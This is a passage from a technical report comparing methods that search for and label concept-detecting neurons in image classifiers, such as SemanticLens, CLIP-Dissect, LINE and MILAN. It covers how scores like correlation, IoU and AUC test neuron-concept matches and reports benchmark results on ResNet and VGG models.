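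*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to label neurons one at a time. It starts with a list of ten ImageNet class names, five whose photographs activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. A language model receives the list with its scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator produces five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The new concept joins the list, and the cycle runs ten times. Finally, the language model suggests a concept that sums up the best three, and LINE scores that too. The highest-scoring concept becomes the label.

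For one neuron, the initial list included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. It then proposed "table-based exercise" as a summary, but this scored lower than "weightlifting". On average, about a quarter of the neurons ended up with a label from the language model that wasn't in the initial vocabulary.

LINE's score would need adjusting for a search, because neurons differ in how strongly they usually respond. Suppose neuron A averages 12 on generated watermarks and neuron B averages 3, so A ranks first. Suppose also that on ordinary photographs A averages 11 with a standard deviation of 2, and B averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Watermarks then raise A by only half a standard deviation, but they raise B by five. LINE doesn't need this correction because it only compares concepts for the same neuron.

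The generator also has to depict the right thing. LINE prompts the generator for "a realistic photo of" the concept, with a random camera angle and lighting. For "watermark", this could easily produce a sheet of watermarked paper instead of an agency's stamp across a photograph of an ox, though a user would see this in the pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that generators may be inadequate in specialized fields such as medical imaging. Image generation is also slow, taking up 88 per cent of LINE's computing time.

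### Searching written descriptions

Another approach is to write a description of every neuron and then search the text. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a method for this called MILAN. For each of about 20,000 neurons, its developers showed three people the image regions that most activated the neuron and asked them to describe what the regions had in common. They then trained a captioning network on the descriptions, and it can describe the neurons of other models. It chooses among candidate descriptions with the score log p(d|E) − 0.2 × log p(d), where E is the neuron's image regions and d is a description. The second term lowers the score of phrases that would suit almost any neuron.

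The MILAN experiments included two keyword searches. For the first, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the class name written in a corner. They then searched the descriptions of 1,024 of its neurons for "text", "word" or "letter", and found 300 matches. For the second, they searched descriptions of neurons from several ImageNet classifiers for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and checked the results by eye. They found 213 neurons that respond to human faces, and another 142 in versions of the classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces.

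Both searches used several keywords, since a search for "text" would miss a neuron described as "letters". A more serious problem is that a description leaves out most of what a neuron responds to. People associated one neuron with sea life, but MILAN described it as "similar color patterns", so no keyword about the sea would find it. Using a text encoder to compare the query with the descriptions could handle synonyms, but it couldn't recover details that the descriptions omit.

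More recent methods use general vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text and don't need special training on neurons. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to describe sparse autoencoder features. One of the paper's methods shows the model the five images that activate a feature most. The model described one feature as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". A search for "bird" would return that feature, although it seems to respond to the branches.

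The alternative is to give the vision-language model a blank white image and add the feature to the internal values of its image-processing half. The language half then describes what the image appears to contain. For the same feature, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries and did not mention a bird. This works because the features come from inside the vision-language model. An ordinary image classifier has no language half, so it would need the first method or an added connection to a language model.

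### Learning the connection from examples

SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect use fixed formulas to connect neurons with words. *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains the connection instead. It runs 100,000 ImageNet photographs through the classifier and records all the activations in one layer for each photograph. A small linear network learns to turn each set of activations into a vector in CLIP's space. Training moves this vector closer to CLIP's vectors for the photograph and for the name of the class the classifier predicted, and away from those for other photographs and classes.

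To get the vector of a single neuron, Shi and colleagues set all the other activations in the layer to zero and pass the result through the trained network. Because the network is linear, a larger activation makes the neuron's vector longer but doesn't change its direction. The score for a concept is the cosine between the neuron's vector and the concept's. They use these scores both to search for neurons ("concept-to-mechanism localization") and to label them ("mechanism-to-concept description").

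Shi and colleagues include the predicted class in MICLIP's training because they want the vectors to reflect how the classifier uses a neuron as well as what the neuron responds to. They don't assume that a neuron's meaning lies in the images that activate it most. But including predictions in the training can't by itself distinguish a neuron that helps cause the answer "ox" from one that only tends to be active when the classifier gives that answer.

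### What a new search term requires

The methods differ most in how much work they need before the first search. Oikarinen and Weng timed three of them on five layers of a ResNet-50, using the same hardware. CLIP-Dissect labelled all the neurons in under 4 minutes, MILAN in about 56, and Network Dissection in more than 4 hours. For someone who wants to try many search terms, however, the work that each new term requires may matter more:

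| Method | Needed in advance | Work for a new term | Terms it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | Images and an image-text encoder | Encode a few short strings | Any text the encoder handles well |
| Network Dissection | Images with marked regions | Mark the concept by hand, unless it is already marked | Marked concepts |
| Open-vocabulary segmentation | Images and a segmentation model | Redraw the regions in all the images | Anything the model can outline |
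| INVERT | Images with labels | Label the images by hand, unless they already have the label | Labelled concepts and their combinations |
| CLIP-Dissect | Images, an image-text encoder and a word list | Encode the word and recompute the probabilities | Any text the encoder handles well |
| Generated images | An image generator | Generate images and run the classifier on them | Anything the generator can depict |
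| Written descriptions | A model that describes each neuron's images | Search the text | Any word, if the descriptions mention the concept |
| MICLIP | An image-text encoder and a network trained for each layer | Encode the text | Any text the encoder handles well |

SemanticLens, CLIP-Dissect and MICLIP accept any search term and are fast to query, but all three rely on CLIP or a similar encoder. If the encoder misrepresents "watermark", all three could return the same wrong neurons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Ranking the neurons by AUC on a few dozen hand-picked watermarked photographs takes more effort, but it is a more independent check because it doesn't use the encoder.

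## How can a match between a neuron and a concept be tested?

A search ranks some neuron first even if the classifier hasn't learned the concept, so the user has to check the result against images. One check is what share of the images that activate the neuron show the concept. Another is what share of the images that show the concept activate the neuron. The imagined lettering neuron does well on the second check but badly on the first.

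Oikarinen and colleagues call the first share recall and the second precision, because they treat the concept as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. Recall is the share of firings that the concept predicts, and precision is the share of its predictions that come true. Many papers swap the two names, which makes sense if you think of the neuron as a watermark detector. This report follows Oikarinen and colleagues' usage from here on.

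### A neuron for pets

In an example from the same paper, six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three and on nothing else. Four candidate names for it get these scores:

| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. Recall doesn't count the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are animals but don't activate the neuron. Precision favours names that are too narrow, so "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet". IoU, which here counts whole images instead of pixels, penalises names that are too broad or too narrow, so only "pet" gets a perfect score.

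A search keeps the concept fixed and compares neurons, which turns these weaknesses around. Take the 10,000 photographs with the lettering neuron and the watermark neuron, and add a third neuron that fires only on 20 photographs with one particular agency's stamp:

| Neuron | Fires on | Of these, watermarked | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 1,800 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
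| Watermarks | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One stamp | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The stamp neuron has the highest recall, although it misses 80 of the 100 watermarked photographs. The lettering neuron and the watermark neuron have the same precision. A user who judges a search result by the neuron's top images is estimating recall, and only for the strongest activations. The stamp neuron would pass that inspection. The lettering neuron might pass it too, if watermarks activate it a little more than shop signs do.

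### Comparing two lists of numbers

Oikarinen and colleagues built the NeuronEval framework around this idea, and it treats every test as a comparison of two vectors. For each probing image, the activation vector holds the neuron's activation, and the concept vector holds the probability that the image shows the concept. With human raters, this probability can be the share who said yes. Some scores need yes-or-no values, so the tester counts the neuron as firing on a fixed fraction of the images with the highest activations, such as the top 0.5 per cent, and rounds the concept's probabilities to 0 or 1.

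Evaluations from 19 studies fit the framework. They differ in the score, the source of the concept vector, the probing dataset, and whether they compare whole images or smaller pieces such as pixels. Oikarinen and colleagues also advise testing a match on different images from those used to find it, so an embedding computed from a neuron's 30 top images needs to be tested on other images. The framework covers only which images activate a neuron, not how changing the neuron's value affects the classifier's output.

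Correlation uses the activations as they are, without a cutoff for firing:

correlation(aₖ, c) = average over x of [(aₖ(x) − mean of aₖ) / sd of aₖ] × [(c(x) − mean of c) / sd of c]

Here c(x) is the concept's value for image x and sd is the standard deviation. An image contributes a large positive amount if it activates the neuron strongly and shows a rare concept. Cosine similarity between the two vectors is the same calculation without subtracting the means. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and since it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), it ranks matches in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision as the threshold on the concept's values falls and recall grows.

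### Removing and adding labels

A useful score should fall when the concept becomes a worse match for the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues used two tests to check 18 scores for this. Both tests start with a neuron and the concept that fits it best. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the concept's labels, which is like describing a neuron that responds to pets as "dog". The extra-labels test adds labels to random images until the concept has twice as many, which is like describing the same neuron as "animal". A score passes if, in each test, it drops by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 for more than 90 per cent of neurons.

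They ran the tests on six sets of units from vision models and two from language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. One of the sets was the 2,048 fourth-stage neurons of a ResNet-50. Here is the share of those neurons for which each score dropped:

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 0% |
| Precision | 47% | 100% |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 47% | 100% |
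| Mean activation difference | 46% | 100% |
| IoU and F1 | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 100% | 98% |
| AUPRC | 99% | 100% |

Recall never drops in the extra-labels test because adding labels can't reduce the number of activating images that show the concept. Removing half the labels leaves precision the same on average, so by chance it falls for about half the neurons and rises for most of the others.

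Only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1 passed when results were averaged over all the tests, and some individual results were weak. On the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, IoU and F1 detected missing labels for only 57 per cent of neurons. The true concepts of the ResNet-50's fourth-stage neurons are unknown, so the researchers used the label with the highest IoU, which gave IoU an advantage. Correlation did at least as well on those neurons without that advantage.

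Random labels only crudely imitate names that are too broad or too narrow. But when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random labels with real broader and narrower categories, the same five scores still passed.

### Why rare concepts cause trouble

AUC and the mean activation difference (MAD) fail mainly because most concepts are rare. MAD is the neuron's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on the others. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 on 50 watermarked photographs out of 50,000 and 0 on the rest, so its AUC and MAD are both 1. If we delete 25 of the watermark labels, the neuron fires on 25 photographs now counted as having no watermark, but these are only 25 out of 49,975. AUC falls to 0.99975 (counting ties as half) and MAD to 0.9995, while IoU falls to 0.5.

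The same arithmetic affects searches. A neuron that fires equally on those 50 watermarked photographs and on 50 photographs of chain-link fences has an AUC of 0.9995 for "watermark", although half of the photographs that activate it show fences. An engineer who ranks neurons by AUC on a few dozen watermarked photographs should check the top-ranked ones with another score. Swapping the roles of neuron and concept in the AUC doesn't help, because that version fails the extra-labels test instead.

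Most of the 18 scores passed both tests when the simulated concepts appeared in 10 per cent of the images. But each ImageNet class accounts for only 0.1 per cent of the images, and a watermark could be even rarer.

Adding a few random images to the top ones doesn't solve the problem either. Oikarinen and colleagues measured correlation on 25 images from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones. In the extra-labels test, the correlation dropped for only 60 per cent of neurons on average. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, doubling its labels adds one label per thousand images, so the chance that any of the 25 random images gets one is only about 2.5 per cent.

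A score that passes both tests isn't necessarily good, so the researchers also used neurons whose concepts they knew, mostly output neurons. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how consistently the right pairs ranked above the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. This is close to what a search needs, because a search ranks scores from different neurons in one list. For an ImageNet transformer with only the 1,000 class names as concepts, recall scored 0.999. After they added 400 broader categories, with a constructed neuron for each, recall fell to 0.08, while correlation scored 0.94.

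Cosine similarity came second to correlation on average, but it is sensitive to a constant added to a neuron's activations. Adding 1 to every activation of the concept neurons in a bird classifier reduced its result from 0.90 to 0.04 and left the other scores' results unchanged. The next layer of a network can cancel such a constant, so the constant carries no information about what a neuron detects. This makes correlation the safest choice of the five scores.

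### Labels from datasets and paid raters

Every score depends on the concept vector. Labelled datasets are the simplest source of this vector, but they seldom include the concept a user has in mind.

Human raters can label any concept they recognise. Most earlier studies showed them only the images that activated a neuron most, partly because this is cheap. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and a concept's presence across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They paid $0.06 for a task of 15 images, or $0.004 per judgement. At that rate, having three raters label every image would have cost $600 for a single neuron and concept.

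A random sample of a few hundred images would be affordable, but it would probably contain no example of a rare concept. The researchers therefore drew some images more often than others. Correlation is an average of products, and most of its value comes from the few images where the product is large. They estimated the concept's values with SigLIP, an image-text encoder similar to CLIP, and drew each image with a probability roughly proportional to

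|standardised activation × standardised SigLIP estimate|

An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much, to correct for the uneven sampling. With this correction, the uneven sample gave about the same accuracy as a uniform sample thirty times as large. The correction keeps SigLIP's mistakes from biasing the result much on average, but it can't help when a sample contains none of the images that SigLIP got wrong.

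Raters also make mistakes. In a trial where nine raters judged each of 300 images, 13 per cent of the judgements were wrong. Such errors are a serious problem for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 photographs have a watermark, raters with this error rate would correctly mark about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the image shows the concept. Suppose two raters both see a watermark. With a prior of 1 per cent, the probability that there is one is

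(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

With a prior of 50 per cent, it is 0.98. The researchers tried a prior of 1 per cent for every image, and also tried SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior. With SigLIP's estimates, they needed about a fifth as many ratings as with averaging or a majority vote.

In the main study, two raters judged each of 90 images per neuron-concept pair, at a cost of $0.72 per pair. The study tested 100 neurons from each of two classifiers, with names from five labelling methods. The resulting 1,000 pairs cost $720 in total, against an estimated $108,000 without the savings. Based on the trial, the researchers expected the correlations to be off by about 12 per cent with the SigLIP prior and 16 per cent with the flat one. That is accurate enough to recognise a bad match but not to choose between two similar neurons. The raters weren't specialists,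 so the method would suit an everyday concept such as "watermark" much better than a specialist one such as "blue-whitish veil".

### Generated images

An image generator can supply examples of a concept without any raters. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use one to test names for neurons. They generate images from the name, run them through the classifier, and compare the neuron's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the AUC, with the generated images as the ones that show the concept. The other is

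MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / sd on control images

Unlike LINE's plain average, this puts all neurons on the same scale.

Kopf and colleagues compared two image generators and five prompts, to choose one of each, by how closely the images resembled real photographs of 50 ImageNet classes. Prompts for close-ups worked well for objects, and plainer ones such as "photo of" worked better for scenes. In four ImageNet classifiers, output neurons responded slightly more to generated images of their class than to real ones, but the two ranges of responses overlapped heavily.

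They then tested names they knew to be right, using 50 output neurons from each classifier. The true class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for the true names and close to 0 for the random ones. This test is much easier than telling "watermark" from "lettering", because a random class is usually nothing like the right one.

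AUC and MAD also fail the missing-labels test, and Oikarinen and colleagues explain why generated images encourage their use. Some of the control photographs will contain unlabelled watermarks, but these barely affect either score because a few strong activations among thousands of control images make little difference. For the same reason, the scores barely drop if the neuron also fires on fences. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall by asking raters about the top images, then combining the two into F1. The lettering neuron, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.05, would get an F1 of about 0.09.

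The same names can do well on one test and poorly on another. LINE, which finds names by generating images, produced names for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet that had an average AUC of 0.97 in CoSy. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used SigLIP to estimate how well real photographs fitted each name, the correlation between those estimates and the neuron's activations averaged only 0.08. The two numbers are on different scales, and SigLIP's errors may have lowered the correlation, but an AUC close to 1 doesn't mean that a name accounts for most of what a neuron does.

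LINE and CoSy normally use the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different one, its CoSy scores fell, while its correlations with SigLIP stayed about the same. Some of the original score therefore came from using one generator both to find the names and to test them.

### A second encoder as judge

A test has the same weakness if both it and the search rely on an image-text encoder. SigLIP can estimate a concept's value for all 50,000 images without any raters, but its estimates are imperfect even for ordinary classes. In the test with 1,400 output neurons and broader categories, correlation's result fell from 0.94 to 0.70 when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the true labels with SigLIP's.

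Random errors of this kind lower the correlation for a good match. Errors that both encoders share are more dangerous, because they make a bad match look good. Suppose MobileCLIP, which runs the search, places captions printed on photographs close to "watermark" and so returns a neuron for captions. If SigLIP, the judge, makes the same mistake, it marks the captioned photographs as watermarked, and the neuron gets a high correlation. Using a different encoder as judge removes only the errors that the two don't share, and they probably share many because both learned from images with accompanying text.

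In the crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues scored the five labelling methods with SigLIP alone as well as with paid raters. The two rankings were much the same, and they concluded that SigLIP's scores are reliable. But they had also used SigLIP to choose the images that the raters saw and to set the prior in one of the two versions, and the winning method used SigLIP to find its names. In the other version, which used a flat prior, the winner stayed the same, but one method rose from fourth place to second on the ResNet-50, although its lead over the third was well within the margin of error. The study supports using SigLIP to compare methods over many neurons, but it doesn't show that SigLIP is reliable for one particular neuron and an unusual concept. Labelling a hundred or so images by hand would check that directly.

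### What statistics can guarantee

Even with perfect labels, a score computed on a sample of images is only an estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large the error can be. They point out that finding a concept for a neuron resembles machine learning in reverse, because the aim is to find a concept that matches a given part of a network rather than a network that matches given labels. The theory used to predict how well a network will do on new data can therefore be adapted to neurons.

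For accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, the bound is

r = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of images and N is the number of candidate concepts. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, all N estimates are within r of their true values. The candidate with the highest estimate is then at most 2r worse than the truly best one. The theorem is about many concepts for one neuron, but the argument works equally well for one concept and many neurons, with N as the number of neurons.

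For other scores, n shrinks to the number of images that matter. For IoU, these are the images that activate the neuron or show the concept. For AUC, n becomes n × ρ × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of images with the concept. A search over 3,840 neurons with 50,000 images, δ = 0.05 and a concept in 0.1 per cent of the images gives these bounds:

| Score | Images that matter | r |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50,000 | 0.011 |
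| IoU, if each neuron fires on 500 images | at least 500 | at most 0.11 |
| AUC | about 50 | 0.35 |

The bound for AUC is too wide to be useful here. In simulations with a concept this rare, Yan and colleagues also found that estimates of AUC were much less reliable than those of IoU. (They use "recall" and "precision" the opposite way round from NeuronEval.) Accuracy has the tightest bound, but it is nearly worthless as a test because a neuron that never fires agrees with "watermark" on 99.9 per cent of the images. Accuracy also failed both label tests.

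The theorem assumes a finite list of candidates and probing images drawn independently from the population of interest. A bound computed from ImageNet photographs therefore doesn't apply to hospital scans. The theorem also takes the labels as given, so the bound doesn't account for an encoder's mistakes.

Yan and colleagues also measured how much a neuron's label depends on which images are in the probing dataset. They drew a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some images appeared more than once and others not at all. They then labelled the neuron again, and repeated the whole process 100 times. For a ResNet-50, the most frequent label from CLIP-Dissect appeared in 67 per cent of runs on average, and the one from Network Dissection in 79 per cent. For another network, ConvNeXt, the figures were 54 and 28 per cent.

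The user can also keep a set of labels instead of one, adding the most frequent first until the set accounts for, say, 95 of the 100 runs. Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right concept. If the right concept were outside the set, at most five runs could have returned it, which is very unlikely when each run is usually right.

This proof also assumes that the right concept is on the list of candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some margin. "Right" means only that the concept has the highest true score, so the guarantee is no better than the score itself. In practice nobody knows the margin, so the user can't calculate the probability. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent, although they reuse the same images. The set is best read as a measure of stability. A neuron whose label keeps changing needs more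 images or has no single good name.

A search can use the same procedure by counting how often a neuron stays among the top results. Repeated runs can reuse the activations and the encoder's vectors, so 100 runs of CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt added only about 30 per cent to the computing time.

### Testing a neuron that a search has returned

Suppose a search for "watermark" has returned a neuron. An engineer with an afternoon to spare could test it like this:

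1. Take photographs that played no part in the search, and decide in advance what counts as a watermark. Do captions count? Do printed dates?
2. Draw photographs from the whole range of activations that count as firing, not only from the top 30. Label them without looking at the activations. The share with watermarks estimates recall.
3. Collect about 50 watermarked photographs without using the neuron or the encoder that ran the search. The share that activate the neuron estimates precision.
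4. Add photographs that don't activate the neuron and compute the correlation, giving less weight to any kind of image that the sample contains too many of. Do the same for rival names, such as "lettering" and "fence", and for the next few neurons in the ranking.
5. Repeat the search on resampled images, and the test on photographs from a different source. If the neuron drops out of the top results or a rival name overtakes "watermark", look at the photographs responsible before relying on the match.

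## How well does the search work on real classifiers?

Dreyer and colleagues show which neurons SemanticLens returned for their own example queries, and they compare its labels with those of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect in a benchmark. The published evidence does not include an error rate for the search.

### What the example queries returned

Most of the examples use ResNet50v2, a ResNet-50 trained for 600 passes through the images instead of the original's 90. Dreyer and colleagues searched all 3,840 neurons at the ends of its four stages. The two neurons closest to the text "person" were 1216, which responds to hijabs, and 1454, which responds to dark skin. The classifier also uses neuron 1454 to recognise steel drums, which the researchers see as a possible sign of unfairness.

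These results could be good or bad, depending on what the user wanted. Most people in photographs don't wear a hijab, so neuron 1216 would detect people poorly. But an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier has neurons for people's religion or skin colour would find both useful. Anyone counting right and wrong results would need a rule for such cases.

The query "watermark" returned neurons for watermarks and for other text laid over photographs, so the imagined lettering neuron may have real counterparts. A user who wants only watermarks still has to sort the results by hand. The search is still an advance on earlier work, which, according to Dreyer and colleagues, found watermark neurons more or less by chance.

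A search for "Bioluminescence" found neurons that respond to glowing organisms, although ImageNet has no such class. "Hamburg" found neurons that respond to harbours and ships. Dreyer and colleagues describe this as an abstract representation of a whole city. A simpler explanation is that the classifier has learned to recognise harbours and the encoder places pictures of harbours near the name of a famous port. Searching for "harbour" and "Rotterdam" would help to decide between these explanations. If all three queries returned the same neurons, there would be little reason to call them Hamburg neurons.

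Another group of queries tests finer distinctions: "animal snout", "dog snout", "cat snout", "animal fur" and "leopard fur". Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the search can distinguish a general concept from a more specific one. Their evidence is the concept examples shown in the paper. A stronger test would measure whether the top neuron for "cat snout" responds more to cats than to dogs in photographs not used in the search.

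The paper runs the query "human face" on the last feature layers of six ImageNet classifiers: three VGGs (an older convolutional design) and three ResNets. It shows ten neurons for each classifier. The search returns neurons even if the classifier has none for faces, so the user has to judge the results by their alignment scores and pictures.

The researchers chose all these queries as illustrations. They don't count how many of the ten neurons in each list are wrong, or how many suitable neurons are missing from it. The number missing could be large. When Dreyer and colleagues labelled the 2,048 neurons of ResNet50v2's last stage, 146 got the label "dog", so a list of ten could contain at most 7 per cent of those.

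Counting the neurons that the search misses would require checking every neuron against the query. Oikarinen and colleagues paid raters $0.72 per neuron-concept pair in their crowdsourcing study. At that rate, checking all 3,840 neurons for a single query would cost about $2,800.

### How the benchmark scores a label

The benchmark covers five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet50v2, ResNet101v2, VGG13, VGG16 and VGG19. Dreyer and colleagues published it in the January 2025 preprint, seven months before the journal version, which Fraunhofer HHI (2025) dates to 14 August 2025. They took the first 200 neurons in the last feature layer of each classifier and labelled them three times, with a different set of labels each time:

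- the 1,000 ImageNet class names
- 1,344 labels from Broden
- 531 labels from PACO, a dataset of the parts and attributes of common objects, such as "mug handle"

An image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, produced 40 images for each label. The score of label t for neuron k is

score(k, t) = (rₖ(t) − lowest rₖ) / (highest rₖ − lowest rₖ)

Here rₖ(t) is the neuron's average activation on the 40 images for t, and the lowest and highest values are taken across all labels in the set. Suppose a neuron averages 9 on generated images of lettering, 7 on watermarks and 1 on dogs, and every other label falls between 1 and 9. Then "lettering" scores 1, "dog" scores 0 and "watermark" scores (7 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.75.

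An average score of 0.75 could mean that every label scored 0.75, or that 150 neurons got the best available label and 50 got the worst, so it doesn't show that three quarters of the labels are right. The score also depends on the label set. If "lettering" were not in the set and no other label averaged more than 7, "watermark" would score 1. The best available label for each neuron scores 1, however badly it fits, so scores from different label sets aren't comparable.

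*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026), an extension of SemanticLens from the same institute, avoids this dependence. It divides the neuron's average activation on the generated images by its highest activation on the probing dataset, so adding or removing other labels doesn't change a label's score.

### Results for ResNets and VGGs

These are the benchmark's results for two of the classifiers, with averages over all five:

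| Classifier | Label set | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2 | ImageNet | 0.754 | 0.713 | 0.797 | 0.055 |
| ResNet50v2 | Broden | 0.448 | 0.490 | 0.343 | 0.086 |
| ResNet50v2 | PACO | 0.488 | 0.448 | 0.279 | 0.129 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.179 |
| VGG16 | Broden | 0.394 | 0.493 | 0.465 | 0.196 |
| VGG16 | PACO | 0.508 | 0.476 | 0.382 | 0.240 |
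| Average of five | ImageNet | 0.671 | 0.708 | 0.738 | 0.129 |
| Average of five | Broden | 0.448 | 0.539 | 0.449 | 0.152 |
| Average of five | PACO | 0.507 | 0.481 | 0.355 | 0.195 |

All three methods do far better than random labels. Dreyer and colleagues fairly call SemanticLens comparable to the other two. CLIP-Dissect comes first in seven of the 15 combinations of classifier and label set, and SemanticLens and INVERT come first in four each. The average scores over all 15 are 0.576 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.542 for SemanticLens and 0.514 for INVERT.

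The standard errors are about 0.02, so some of the differences are too small to interpret. On ResNet50v2 with ImageNet labels, INVERT leads SemanticLens by 0.043, about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference if we treat the two averages as independent. INVERT also has an advantage there because it is given each photograph's class, while SemanticLens comes close without using any labelled images.

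The gap is much clearer on VGG16 with Broden labels, where SemanticLens scores 0.394 and CLIP-Dissect 0.493, a difference of more than three standard errors. The other VGGs show the same pattern, and SemanticLens comes last of the three methods on every VGG with both Broden and ImageNet labels.

SemanticLens does best with PACO, where it comes first on four of the five classifiers. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that cropping is the reason. A mug handle takes up a small part of a photograph, so a method that uses the whole photograph may miss it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by running SemanticLens without cropping. The case for choosing SemanticLens is stronger when searching for parts of objects than for whole objects.

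### Why random labels score 0.5 in the early stages

A search covers all four stages of a ResNet, but the main benchmark tests only the last. Dreyer and colleagues also labelled the first 200 neurons in each of the other stages of ResNet50v2. With ImageNet class names, the scores were:

| Stage | Neurons in the stage | Random labels | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
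| 1 | 256 | 0.482 | 0.577 | 0.583 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.506 | 0.583 | 0.624 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.378 | 0.516 | 0.609 | 0.661 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 0.055 | 0.754 | 0.713 | 0.797 |

SemanticLens scores moderately well in the first two stages, but so do random labels, at about 0.5. Dreyer and colleagues explain that the labels don't suit these neurons, so the gap between a neuron's strongest and weakest responses is small, which inflates the score.

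A random label's average score depends on where the average label falls in the gap between the worst and best labels. A small gap isn't quite enough to explain a high score, because the formula stretches every gap to the same length. Suppose a neuron in the last stage averages 10 on one label's images and 0 on those of the other 999. A random label then scores 0.001 on average. An early neuron for diagonal edges might average between 1.0 and 1.2 on every label, because nearly all photographs contain some diagonal edges. If the labels are spread evenly over that range, a random one scores 0.5 on average, even though the best and worst labels hardly differ.

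One can allow for this by calculating the share of the distance from the random score to a perfect score that a method covers. SemanticLens covers (0.754 − 0.055) / (1 − 0.055), or 74 per cent, in the fourth stage, and 18, 16 and 22 per cent in the first three. With Broden labels, which ought to suit early neurons better because they include colours and textures, it covers at most about 11 per cent in each of the first three stages.

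These three stages contain 1,792 of the 3,840 neurons, or 47 per cent. When a search returns one of them, the benchmark gives little reason to trust the match. The match may still be right, because the neuron could have a clear concept that the query names but none of the label sets include. Early and late neurons are ranked together, so a user should look especially carefully at any early ones near the top.

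### Prompt templates and encoders

Dreyer and colleagues also varied the settings to see which ones affect the labels. These are average scores over the five classifiers and three label sets, with the default average pooling:

| Encoder | SemanticLens, no templates | SemanticLens, templates | CLIP-Dissect, no templates | CLIP-Dissect, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 0.454 | 0.518 | 0.577 | 0.586 |
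| LAION's CLIP | 0.435 | 0.491 | 0.569 | 0.580 |
| MobileCLIP-S2 | 0.497 | 0.542 | 0.576 | 0.576 |

Templates raise SemanticLens's score from 0.497 to 0.542 with MobileCLIP, and by slightly more with the other two encoders. They hardly affect CLIP-Dissect. The gain matters to users of the SemanticLens package, which applies no templates unless the user supplies them. The null vector can't change which label is best for a neuron, so the gain presumably comes from the wording of the query.

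The choice of encoder also affects SemanticLens more than CLIP-Dissect. With templates, SemanticLens's scores range from 0.491 to 0.542, while CLIP-Dissect's range from 0.576 to 0.586. This may be because CLIP-Dissect compares each word with the rest of its word list on every image, which cancels some of an encoder's quirks. SemanticLens depends directly on where the encoder places the average of the crops relative to the text.

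In a separate study, Dreyer and colleagues compared several measures computed from the encoder's vectors with the judgements of more than 218 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. In one task, people judged how similar the concept examples of two neurons were. The measures correlated with the human judgements at above 0.74, and agreement was higher for newer, more capable CLIP models. This supports using the encoder to compare pictures with pictures, as in an image query, but it doesn't test whether the encoder places the right pictures near a word.

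Picking each neuron's top images by maximum instead of average activation makes much less difference. With MobileCLIP and templates, SemanticLens scores 0.542 with the average and 0.537 with the maximum.

### More pictures help ResNets but can hurt VGGs

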